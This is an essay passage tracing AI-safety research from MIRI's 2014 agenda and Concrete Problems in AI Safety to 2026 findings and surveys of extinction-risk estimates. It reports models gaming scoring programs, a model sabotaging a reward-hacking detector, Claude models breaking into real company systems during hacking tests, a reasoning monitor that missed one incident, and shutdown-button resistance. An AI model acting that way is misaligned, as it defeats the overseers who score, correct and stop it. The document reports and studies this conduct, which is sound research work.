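MIRI had published its own list of problems on 23 December 2014 (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a system "aligned" if it is smarter than people and reliably pursues beneficial goals. They asked how to make an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to make the agent cooperate when its programmers correct their mistakes.

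They chose problems that researchers could start on at once and that few others were studying. They left out ordinary program verification, for example, because many people were already working on it. They also preferred problems that people couldn't safely hand over to an early superintelligence. For example, it would be unwise to ask a machine that has a reason to deceive its makers to work out how to prevent deception.

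Most of the agenda is mathematics about ideal reasoners. Soares and Fallenstein defended this approach with an example from the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could do it in principle, by searching the tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers need to understand the full search to judge their shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein thought that general intelligence still lacked a comparable theory.

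In one of their problems, a machine plays a game against an exact copy of itself, and each player can cooperate or defect. A player earns a higher score by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Under standard theory, the machine should treat its copy's choice as fixed and defect. But the copy runs the same program and will make the same choice, so the machine is choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Nobody had a satisfactory general rule for taking such connections between choices into account.

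Another problem comes straight from Yudkowsky's 2008 suggestion that an AI prove each change to its own code safe before making it. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, a MIRI researcher, showed that the obvious way of doing this fails. Suppose the successor acts only when it has proved an action safe. To trust it, the original machine would like to prove, for every action, that if the successor can prove the action safe, then it is safe. But if both machines use the same logical system, a result called Löb's theorem gets in the way:

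If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

Here T is the logical system and P is any statement, such as "this action is safe". A machine that trusted all its successor's proofs could therefore prove every action safe, including disastrous ones. It could avoid this by giving the successor a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. MIRI had found partial solutions in simplified cases. The 2008 proposal had led to mathematical research, which first showed that the proposal didn't work as stated.

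The part of the agenda closest to the 2001 catalogue is corrigibility, a machine's acceptance of correction. Soares and Fallenstein studied it using the example of a shutdown button. A machine that expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if nobody presses the button and 2 if somebody does will try to stop people from pressing it. If the programmers raise the reward for shutting down to 20, it will try to get the button pressed. Stuart Armstrong of FHI proposed making the outcomes equally attractive, in this case by adding 8 units to the original 2. The machine then has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and Fallenstein considered this only a partial solution.

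They also considered a machine that, like the AI Yudkowsky described in 2001, is unsure what its goals should be. It would accept new information about its goals but resist any change to its method of learning them, even if the method was faulty. Yudkowsky had seen that danger and proposed causal validity semantics as a remedy, but thirteen years later his institute listed the problem as open.

For the choice of goals, they wanted machines to learn values from examples. This could go wrong in the same way as Hibbard's smiling faces, so they suggested research on machines that detect ambiguities in their examples and ask about them.

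### The survey for applicants

FLI also compiled *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* to guide grant applicants. It is much broader than MIRI's agenda, partly because its compilers drew on MIRI's list, Russell and colleagues' priorities, and Muehlhauser's suggestions for strategic research. They thanked Yudkowsky for his comments and Bostrom for his "excellent and seminal" book.

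The survey is the only one of these agendas to cite *Creating Friendly AI*, in a section on goal stability. The survey says it is plausible that a machine would keep its goals as it improved itself, but asks whether this is true in general and suggests looking for evidence in how children's values change as they grow up.

They also asked what happens when a machine learns that its goal makes no sense. For example, an AI with the goal of getting as many souls as possible into heaven might encourage compassion and churchgoing, then discover that there are no souls. Keeping the goal stable would not help, because it refers to something that doesn't exist.

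Other questions came from the early debate. The compilers suggested repeating Yudkowsky's AI-box game as an experiment and recording which arguments got the "AI" released. They treated Karnofsky's tool AI as an open question, and noted that nobody had substantiated the common assumption that such a system would be safe.

### A cleaning robot

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which presented AI safety in the terms of ordinary machine learning (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harm caused by poor design. The researchers thought that talk of superintelligence could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Their main example is a robot that cleans an office.

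The robot might cause a negative side effect, such as knocking over a vase because going around it takes longer. It might hack its reward by closing its eyes so that it sees no mess. It might need more supervision than people have time to give, to learn, for instance, that it may throw away sweet wrappers but not mobile phones. The other two problems arise from learning. A robot that experiments with mopping shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket, and methods it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

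Amodei and colleagues tried to turn each worry into something a researcher could measure. For side effects, the simplest idea is to penalise a robot for how far a room is from its original state. But the robot would then try to stop everyone else from changing the room. A better rule compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still. That rule can also fail, since suddenly standing still is a bad idea for a robot carrying a heavy box. They proposed testing such rules in a simulated room, with vases in different places each time, to see whether a robot learned to avoid the vases without being told to.

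For unfamiliar situations, they described a standard statistical correction. If a kind of input *x* has probability *p₀(x)* in training and *p\*(x)* in use, each training example gets the weight

p\*(x) / p₀(x)

For example, if noisy recordings make up 1% of a speech system's training data but 50% of its use, each noisy recording should be given a weight of 50. The method fails for inputs that never appear in training, because the weight would be infinite. The training photos in Yudkowsky's tank story included no tanks in sunshine, so no weighting could have fixed the Army's network. The network would have had to detect that the new photos were too unlike its training photos for it to classify reliably. Amodei and colleagues thought this ability deserved much more research.

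### Tracing the ideas

These agendas may resemble the early failures because researchers took the ideas from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, because they and the researchers both drew on something older, or because people working with real systems found the same problems independently. Citations give some evidence about which happened.

| Early failure | Agenda item | What the researchers cited | Kind of link |
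|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal stomp | Side effects | Armstrong's 2012 work on reduced impact; the frame problem | Documented inheritance from FHI, but not from the 2001 entry; also an older source |
| Wireheading | Reward hacking | MIRI and others on wireheading; Goodhart's law | Documented inheritance, mixed with older sources |
| Technical failure | Distributional shift | Statistics, econometrics and machine learning | Shared older source |
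| Goal stability | Corrigibility | Omohundro, Bostrom and Armstrong | Documented inheritance |

The case that MIRI's agenda inherited ideas from the early accounts is strongest for corrigibility. The agenda, later renamed *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, includes among its supporting papers "Corrigibility" (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong. In 2001 Yudkowsky had described an AI that refuses to let its programmers delete a supergoal, and "Corrigibility" addresses the same difficulty. But the emphasis had shifted from the Friendly AI of 2001, which was supposed to keep its goals through every rewrite, to a machine that must let people change its goals.

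Amodei and colleagues made the connection to wireheading themselves, calling reward hacking a generalisation of it and naming MIRI among those who had studied it. But they also cited Goodhart's law, the economists' observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Both they and MIRI mentioned a 2002 experiment in which a program meant to evolve an oscillating circuit instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. People could find this result striking without knowing the theory of Friendly AI.

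Amodei and colleagues proposed, as one defence against reward hacking, that a machine use its present goals to judge a planned future. This is almost exactly Yudkowsky's argument from 2001. They compared the machine to a person who knows that an addict enjoys the drug but doesn't want to become one. They cited two later papers for similar ideas, one of them by Hibbard, but didn't cite Yudkowsky's version. He may have influenced them indirectly, or they may have thought of it themselves, since the argument is fairly natural once somebody has stated the problem.

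The link from subgoal stomp to side effects is looser. The robot that breaks a vase is pursuing the goal its designer gave it, not mistaking a means for an end, but the designer forgot to mention the vase. Amodei and colleagues credited Armstrong with an informal discussion of "low impact" agents. They also likened the problem of side effects to the frame problem, the difficulty of telling a machine everything that an action leaves unchanged, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969.

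Distributional shift is the problem that draws least on the early accounts. Statisticians were publishing on it by 2000, eight years before Yudkowsky told the tank story, which was already machine-learning folklore. The researchers had also seen it in their own speech recognition systems, which were often highly confident when they were wrong.

None of the four is a clear case of independent rediscovery. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, two of the paper's six writers, had discussed these matters with Yudkowsky in 2013, and a third, Paul Christiano, had worked with MIRI on decision theory. The six thanked Herreshoff and Jessica Taylor of MIRI, Karnofsky, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord for helpful discussions. Their paper and Soares and Fallenstein's both cite Yudkowsky's Oxford chapter and *Superintelligence* but not *Creating Friendly AI*. The 2001 document therefore seems to have reached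 these researchers mostly through later writing and personal contact, which a count of its citations would miss.

The wider AI field soon influenced MIRI as well. Taylor (2016) set out a second MIRI agenda, with eight areas of research on advanced machine-learning systems, including how to avoid large side effects. Many of these areas were already attracting interest outside MIRI.

### What the existential-risk framing added

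The failure catalogues offered little on what governments should do, and Bostrom's side of the field supplied more. CSER's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) quotes the application for the Oxford and Cambridge centre, which promised work on "the strategic implications of powerful AI systems" and on policies to reduce the risks.

FLI's survey shows what such work might involve. It asks whether rules should apply to software, hardware, projects or people, whether anyone could check that developers were obeying them, and what happens when one country bans a technology and others don't. It also cites a paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman on AI races, which suggests that several competing projects may cause more accidents than one, because no team wants to lose. Others thought several projects might be safer, since each could monitor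 the rest, and a designer can't settle that disagreement by improving a goal system.

The idea that a small chance of an enormous loss deserves attention also gave funders a reason to pay for research before anything had gone badly wrong. Some of that money supported people who preferred to leave extinction out of the discussion. One of FLI's 2015 grants, for example, supported Christiano's work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which uses a cleaning robot to illustrate the problems it proposes studying.

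## Since 2016: the catalogued failures in working AI systems

The cleaning robot of 2016 was imaginary, like nearly every machine in the two early accounts, but researchers can now look for the failures on Yudkowsky's list in real systems. Most of the recent evidence comes from large language models. Developers first train these models to predict text, using enormous collections of writing, and then train them further by reinforcement learning. Companies now run them as agents that write programs and use computers for hours at a time.

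### Wireheading and reward hacking

The modern failure most similar to wireheading is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the work the score was supposed to measure.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, described several cases of models cheating on tasks. In one, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster. The model found the correct answer that the scoring program had already worked out, returned it, and interfered with the timing. o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of research-engineering tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR pointed out that the model could see exactly how its work would be scored in the first set.

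o3's cheating closely resembles the Eurisko rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries. It is less like Yudkowsky's planet-consuming AI, because o3 only cheated on the test it was given. Yudkowsky's main reassurance was that an AI would judge a full counter by its existing goals. That also looks weaker now, because it requires the AI to have goals separate from the counter. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the score, so a model that cheats successfully in training may never acquire such goals.

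In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere studied how learning to cheat affects a model's other behavior. They gave a model documents describing ways to fake a pass on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks that they knew were open to such tricks. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to behave badly in other ways. When asked to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program 12% of the time.

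One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The 2001 catalogue treats each failure as a separate fault with its own repair. In this experiment, one fault led to others, and the repair worked by changing what the cheating implied. Because MacDiarmid and colleagues taught the model the tricks and chose vulnerable tasks, their experiment shows that cheating can lead to other bad behaviour but does not measure how often it does.

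Lenat's seal on Eurisko was a simple fix, and developers have nothing as simple for reward hacking in language models. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

### Technical failure and learned goals

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a clear example of what Yudkowsky called technical failure. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a simple video game, where the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. Throughout training, going to the end had earned the same reward as getting the coin, much as tanks and cloudy skies had coincided in Yudkowsky's story. Unlike that story, this result comes from an experiment that other researchers can repeat.

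For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave alarming answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

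In a second version with the same insecure code, the user explained that it was for a computer security class, and the effect disappeared. The model therefore seems to have learned from the intention the examples implied, not just from the code. This supports the general lesson of the tank story, although the tank network learned something cruder than its trainers wanted, while GPT-4o picked up something more abstract, close to a type of character.

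Neither experiment reproduces the most frightening part of the 2008 argument, in which a machine goes wrong only once it is powerful. The failures came from moving the coin in the game and retraining GPT-4o, not from either system becoming more capable.

### Non-malicious mistakes and the 2026 intrusions

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. An outside partner had built the tests, in which a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

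In July 2026, Anthropic described three of these incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It considered them closer to operational failures than to acts of bad intent, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation. On that account, they were non-malicious mistakes in almost exactly the 2001 sense, in which an AI with acceptable goals does harm because of a false belief.

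In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised this explanation. Its researchers had rerun the first three incidents from particular points in their records, changing the evidence shown to the models, which responded very differently.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This case best matches the 2001 entry, because correcting the belief improved the behaviour.

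An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it discovered its error. But when the researchers reran the later part, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Claude Mythos 5 fits the entry worst. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but separate copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When the signs that it was real were clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic called these faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

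The incidents seem to have been non-malicious. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide what the models had done, and some models tried to stop the task. "Mistake" describes what Mythos 5 did less well. Yudkowsky's remedy for mistakes was more knowledge and more computing time, but the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours and Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence. It gave that evidence too little weight when it conflicted with the task. At one stage it looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed, which is a very small-scale example of the convergent subgoals Yudkowsky described.

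His layered mistake detection also had a modern test. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event and looks for reckless behaviour. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's conclusion that everything was simulated, and a second check adds little if it starts from the conclusion of the first. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

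Yudkowsky expected intelligence to make such mistakes rarer, and expected many harmless ones to come before a serious one. The evidence for the first expectation is mixed. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic suspects that better training explains the improvement, but better training is not the same as greater intelligence. The newer models also took the harmful action only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

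Anthropic said it had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier models, which fits the order Yudkowsky expected. But its tests before release had given no warning of anything this severe. A later search of about 481 million records found no further incident as bad as the four. This result is not a failure rate, because most of those records involved no opportunity to break into anything.

### Goals that nobody wrote

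The biggest error in the catalogue is the assumption that programmers would write down an AI's supergoal. Developers of language models instead choose texts, instructions and rewards. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and whatever goals result are spread through those numbers in a form that people can't read directly.

This makes several of the 2001 safeguards hard to apply. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could trace a bad goal back to a typing error and delete it. Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its production models and training data, going back to the Claude 4 series, but found no single cause. Examples appeared in reinforcement learning records but did not become more common as training went on. Adding more training environments aimed at alignment reduced the problem, although nobody could identify the faulty part.

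Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, which roughly matches the less demanding version of Yudkowsky's "flight recorder", a readable log of the AI's thoughts. But the log is less trustworthy than he had hoped. Anthropic concluded that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It had to combine the written reasoning with reruns, follow-up questions and measurements of the model's internal activity, and the measurements gave only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

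### Loosemore's objection

In 2014, Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College, had attacked the idea that an AI works from written goals. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* discussed stories in which a machine told to make people happy puts them all on a drug drip. Loosemore complained that these stories rested on a few questionable ideas and "only cite each other for support", and he named FHI and MIRI among those spreading them.

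Loosemore thought the stories assumed an AI that stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements, calculates which action scores highest, and acts on the result. One badly worded goal can ruin the behavior of such a system. He preferred a design in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Its goals would be spread out and sensitive to context, so no single statement could make it fail. He counted no working general intelligences of the first kind, and he counted the world's roughly seven billion human beings as examples of the second.

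Loosemore also argued that the nanny's behavior would be inconsistent. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning could go wrong and that its makers could have made design errors. If they told the nanny that the drip resulted from such an error, it would have to answer "I don't care" for the story to work, and Loosemore thought no coherent intelligence could do that. He expected it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account.

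Loosemore was largely right about design. Language models are much closer to his network of small elements than to a list of explicit goals. But they still hack their rewards, so spreading goals through a network hasn't been enough to make systems safe.

The argument about consistency is weaker. A machine can know that it makes factual errors and correct all of them without having any reason to change what it ultimately wants. It may also know that its designers gave it a goal they didn't intend, and have no motive to act on that knowledge. Rob Bensinger, later MIRI's head of communications, put this reply in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*.

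Loosemore found a weak spot in Yudkowsky's example of the machine that rewires its programmers' brains. He asked why a machine that was supposed to check with people before acting would rewire them before it checked. The example fails if the machine treats asking first as a firm requirement, but it works if the machine wants only the programmers' approval, because asking is then just one way to get it. Whether the example applies therefore depends largely on which motive training produces.

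### Understanding values and acting on them

Once language models could discuss everyday morality sensibly, people could test these arguments on them. In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, argued that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had expected it to be very difficult to give a computer a usable account of what people value. Yet GPT-4 could judge ordinary situations about as well as most people, and explain its judgements. Developers could ask such a model whether a plan was acceptable, long before anyone had built a superintelligence.

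Barnett argued that one part of the problem, getting a description of human values that people could inspect and use, had turned out easier than the early writing suggested. He thought MIRI should have become more optimistic as a result. He did not claim that alignment was solved, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values.

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the old argument. A capable AI would of course learn what people value, because that helps it predict their behavior. The hard part was getting those values into its preferences as well as its knowledge.

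The texts give each side some support. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter clearly distinguishes understanding people from caring about them, so it is wrong to say he expected superintelligent machines to misunderstand us. But much of *Creating Friendly AI* is about how to convey what programmers mean, through shapers, anchors and careful explanations of their reasons. Language models learn a great deal of this from ordinary text. A model asked to prove a theorem won't try to dismantle the planet to do it, so the golem now looks like a poor guide to what these systems get wrong.

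The experiments also show that a model can understand what people want and still act against it. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted the kind of cheating it had done, and it answered no every time. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 attacked less often when it had reason to think it lacked permission, so its understanding did affect its conduct. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm and mostly carried on. These results favour the reply to Barnett as an account of the remaining danger, but they don't show that the gap between understanding and conduct is as wide or as hard to close as Yudkowsky believed.

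Using a model's judgement as the goal itself also creates a problem. GPT-4 may give sensible answers about the plans people normally propose, but a powerful system searching for the plan with the highest score would also consider strange ones, including any that exploit mistakes in GPT-4's judgement. Good performance on ordinary questions is little evidence that the model would judge those plans correctly. Hibbard's revised proposal, which relied on people's agreement, had much the same problem.

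### The Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* that a staff member had asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, the early writers' favourite example of a harmless-sounding request. The attempt failed, but Claude improved a related result. The hypothesis concerns the "zeros" of a certain function, and Claude raised the share of them known to obey it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

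On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a complete proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. The work took months of repeated effort under expert guidance. Alpöge said he had found the right setting for the argument by analogy with a simpler one, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

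The disaster in the story that LessWrong's wiki calls the *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* requires more than a difficult theorem and a clever machine. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* describes a superintelligent machine whose final goal is the proof. Claude's work on the proof caused no disaster, but Claude was not a superintelligence that could seize the world's resources, and it was working on the proof because somebody had asked for it. Yudkowsky's 2001 theory predicts this for an AI that treats the request as a way of helping people, so the outcome can't count against the theory.

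A system can do extraordinary mathematics without being able to take over the world and without taking its instructions too literally. This counts against the cruder versions of the story, in which a machine able to solve a hard mathematical problem must be either too stupid to see what its user wants or too powerful to stop.

*Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) drew a more hopeful conclusion. Claude kept working on the problem when it could have given up, talked Alpöge into an easier one, or broken into a university's computers to look for somebody else's solution. Snider argued that a system so capable and dependable might also help to solve alignment. A commenter answered that this assumes alignment is roughly as hard as the problem Claude solved. If alignment is much harder, or has no lasting solution, the proof shows that AI has become more capable but brings safety no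 closer. The intrusions earlier in the year are another reason for caution, because they too involved Claude models working persistently on an assigned task.

Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning, calling the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and comparing the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. In the longer version that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including improving AI. Williams suggested instead that the skill may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, so AI systems could prove the hardest theorems but struggle to plan a wedding.

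Being able to "definitely test" a proof also limits what it can reveal about a system's goals. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the hypothesis itself and not some easier statement, and several independent programs had checked the reasoning. Such checks make it very hard to get credit for a proof without a valid one. Few other tasks have a test so hard to cheat, and o3 went looking for the answer key on tasks with weaker tests.

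## Since 2016: probability estimates and the public standing of AI risk

Since 2016, philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters have produced many numerical estimates of a danger that Bostrom had only ranked in 2002. Nobody has a way to check these probabilities of human extinction.

### Ord's table

Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, gave the best-known set of estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years: 1 in 1 million for an asteroid or comet, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, the highest of all. His total for all causes was 1 in 6. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* calls this a 16% chance of extinction, but Ord, like Bostrom, also counted disasters that humanity survives but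 can never recover from.

Ord warned that his figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he explained that he thought there was about a 50% chance that people would build something more intelligent than themselves this century and, if they did, an 80% chance that they would remain in charge of their future. That leaves a 20% chance that they would not, and 50% × 20% gives his 10% estimate for AI. Critics can dispute the two parts separately, which nobody could do with Bostrom's 25%. The 20% is still a personal judgement, and most of the disagreement is about it.

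### Asking the researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the forecasting group that received one of the 2015 grants, has led a series of surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which went to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. Of these, 2,778 responded, or about 15%.

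Each participant answered one of three questions, chosen at random. The first asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The second asked for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome. The third was the same as the first but with a limit of 100 years.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
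|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI advances, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI, no date | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Any AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are so much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. The middle half of the answers to the first question spanned 19 percentage points.

The figure in the second row shouldn't be higher than the one in the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could ruin humanity. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to picture, which is the "unpacking" bias that Sandberg and Bostrom expected in their 2008 questionnaire.

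In a separate question, Grace and colleagues asked participants to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was again 5%, and one participant in ten gave it at least 25%. But 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

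### Forecasters against experts

AI researchers know about AI but have no special record as forecasters. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a tournament held from June to October 2022 brought together specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate at predicting events over short periods. The participants made predictions, argued with one another and had a chance to revise.

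The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. After months of argument, AI experts and superforecasters still differed about eightfold on the chance of extinction caused by AI, with medians of 3% and 0.38%.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later, smaller effort, a structured debate among 22 people whom the organisers picked because they disagreed. The worried side gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, more than 160 times the sceptical side's 0.12%. Both sides had access to the same arguments, so ignorance of the other side's case can't explain the gap.

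The organisers later scored forecasts on 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that had come due by mid-2025 (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). Specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall, so the scores are no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would advance. If faster progress is more dangerous, both estimates may have been too low.

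Forecasters do think faster AI progress is more dangerous. The same organisers now run a regular panel, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its answers from May and June 2026. Panel members estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put this chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

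### The 2008 figure beside the others

| Year | Who | What they estimated | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Oxford conference participants | Extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI | 5% |
| 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | 10% |
| 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 from AI | 3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 from AI | 0.38% |
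| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% |
| 2026 | Expert panel, slow progress | More than 10% of people killed by AI, by 2100 | 2% |
| 2026 | Expert panel, rapid progress | More than 10% of people killed by AI, by 2100 | 10% |

The two 5% figures are answers to different questions, so they don't show that opinion stayed the same for fifteen years. As *Existential risk from AI survey results* notes, the people at the 2008 conference estimated only the chance that superintelligent AI would cause extinction by 2100. The researchers in 2023 could also count outcomes in which people survive without any power, and they had no time limit. Because the later question is much broader, the same answer might even mean that the 2023 researchers were less worried.

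The 2026 panel's estimates are easier to compare with a different 2008 answer, because a tenth of humanity is now about 800 million people, close to the billion deaths to which the conference participants also gave a 5% probability. That 5% falls between the panel's estimates for its two scenarios.

AI's rank among the risks has been more stable than any of the probability estimates. The 2008 estimate of 5% for AI was about a quarter of the 19% for all causes, and Ord's 10% was three-fifths of his total. The median expert in 2026 attributed about 30% of the century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. The tournament's participants disagreed widely about the size of the danger, but they too gave AI the highest risk of extinction. Bostrom's list was meant roughly to provide such a ranking, which can help to divide up a budget when nobody trusts the percentages.

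*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than people's answers. The models learned from much the same writing, probably including the surveys, so their answers are far from being 241 independent judgements.

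### The case against the numbers

Bostrom and Cirkovic had admitted in 2008 that they had no data on some of the risks they described. Critics think this lack of data is a reason to give no probability at all. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, sets out their reasoning. They argue that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism, and that because human extinction by AI has neither, any figure for it is speculation. There is also no settled comparison for AI, and comparing it with earlier inventions gives a very different answer from comparing it with the arrival of a more intelligent species.

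People who collect these estimates concede much of this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found more disagreement about misalignment than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. It described estimates made without base rates as especially hard to calibrate. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, an FHI report, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Philip Tetlock was writing as an insider, since his research had made superforecasters famous.

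Estimates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one experiment that Grace and colleagues mention, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". The AI researchers also gave inconsistent answers. They expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but not to be able to take over every occupation until 2116, though an occupation is roughly a set of tasks.

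They also gave machines even odds of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in the 27 years to 2050. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, after three years. One early success can't refute the forecast, but it fits the tournament's finding that experts had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

The last complaint is that the people who answer may be more worried about AI than their peers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked their audience a nearly identical question, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. Most people who come to such an event are already worried. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, refused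 to take part in the 2023 survey because of how it framed its questions. If many of his colleagues did the same, the survey's median would be too high.

Grace answers this objection fairly well in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The survey invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The strongest evidence is that researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than people also had a median of 5%, a figure that enthusiasts for the subject can't have produced.

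Grace's results are compatible with those of another survey that seems to contradict them. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title with "our survey suggests not". A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which 86% of Grace's respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

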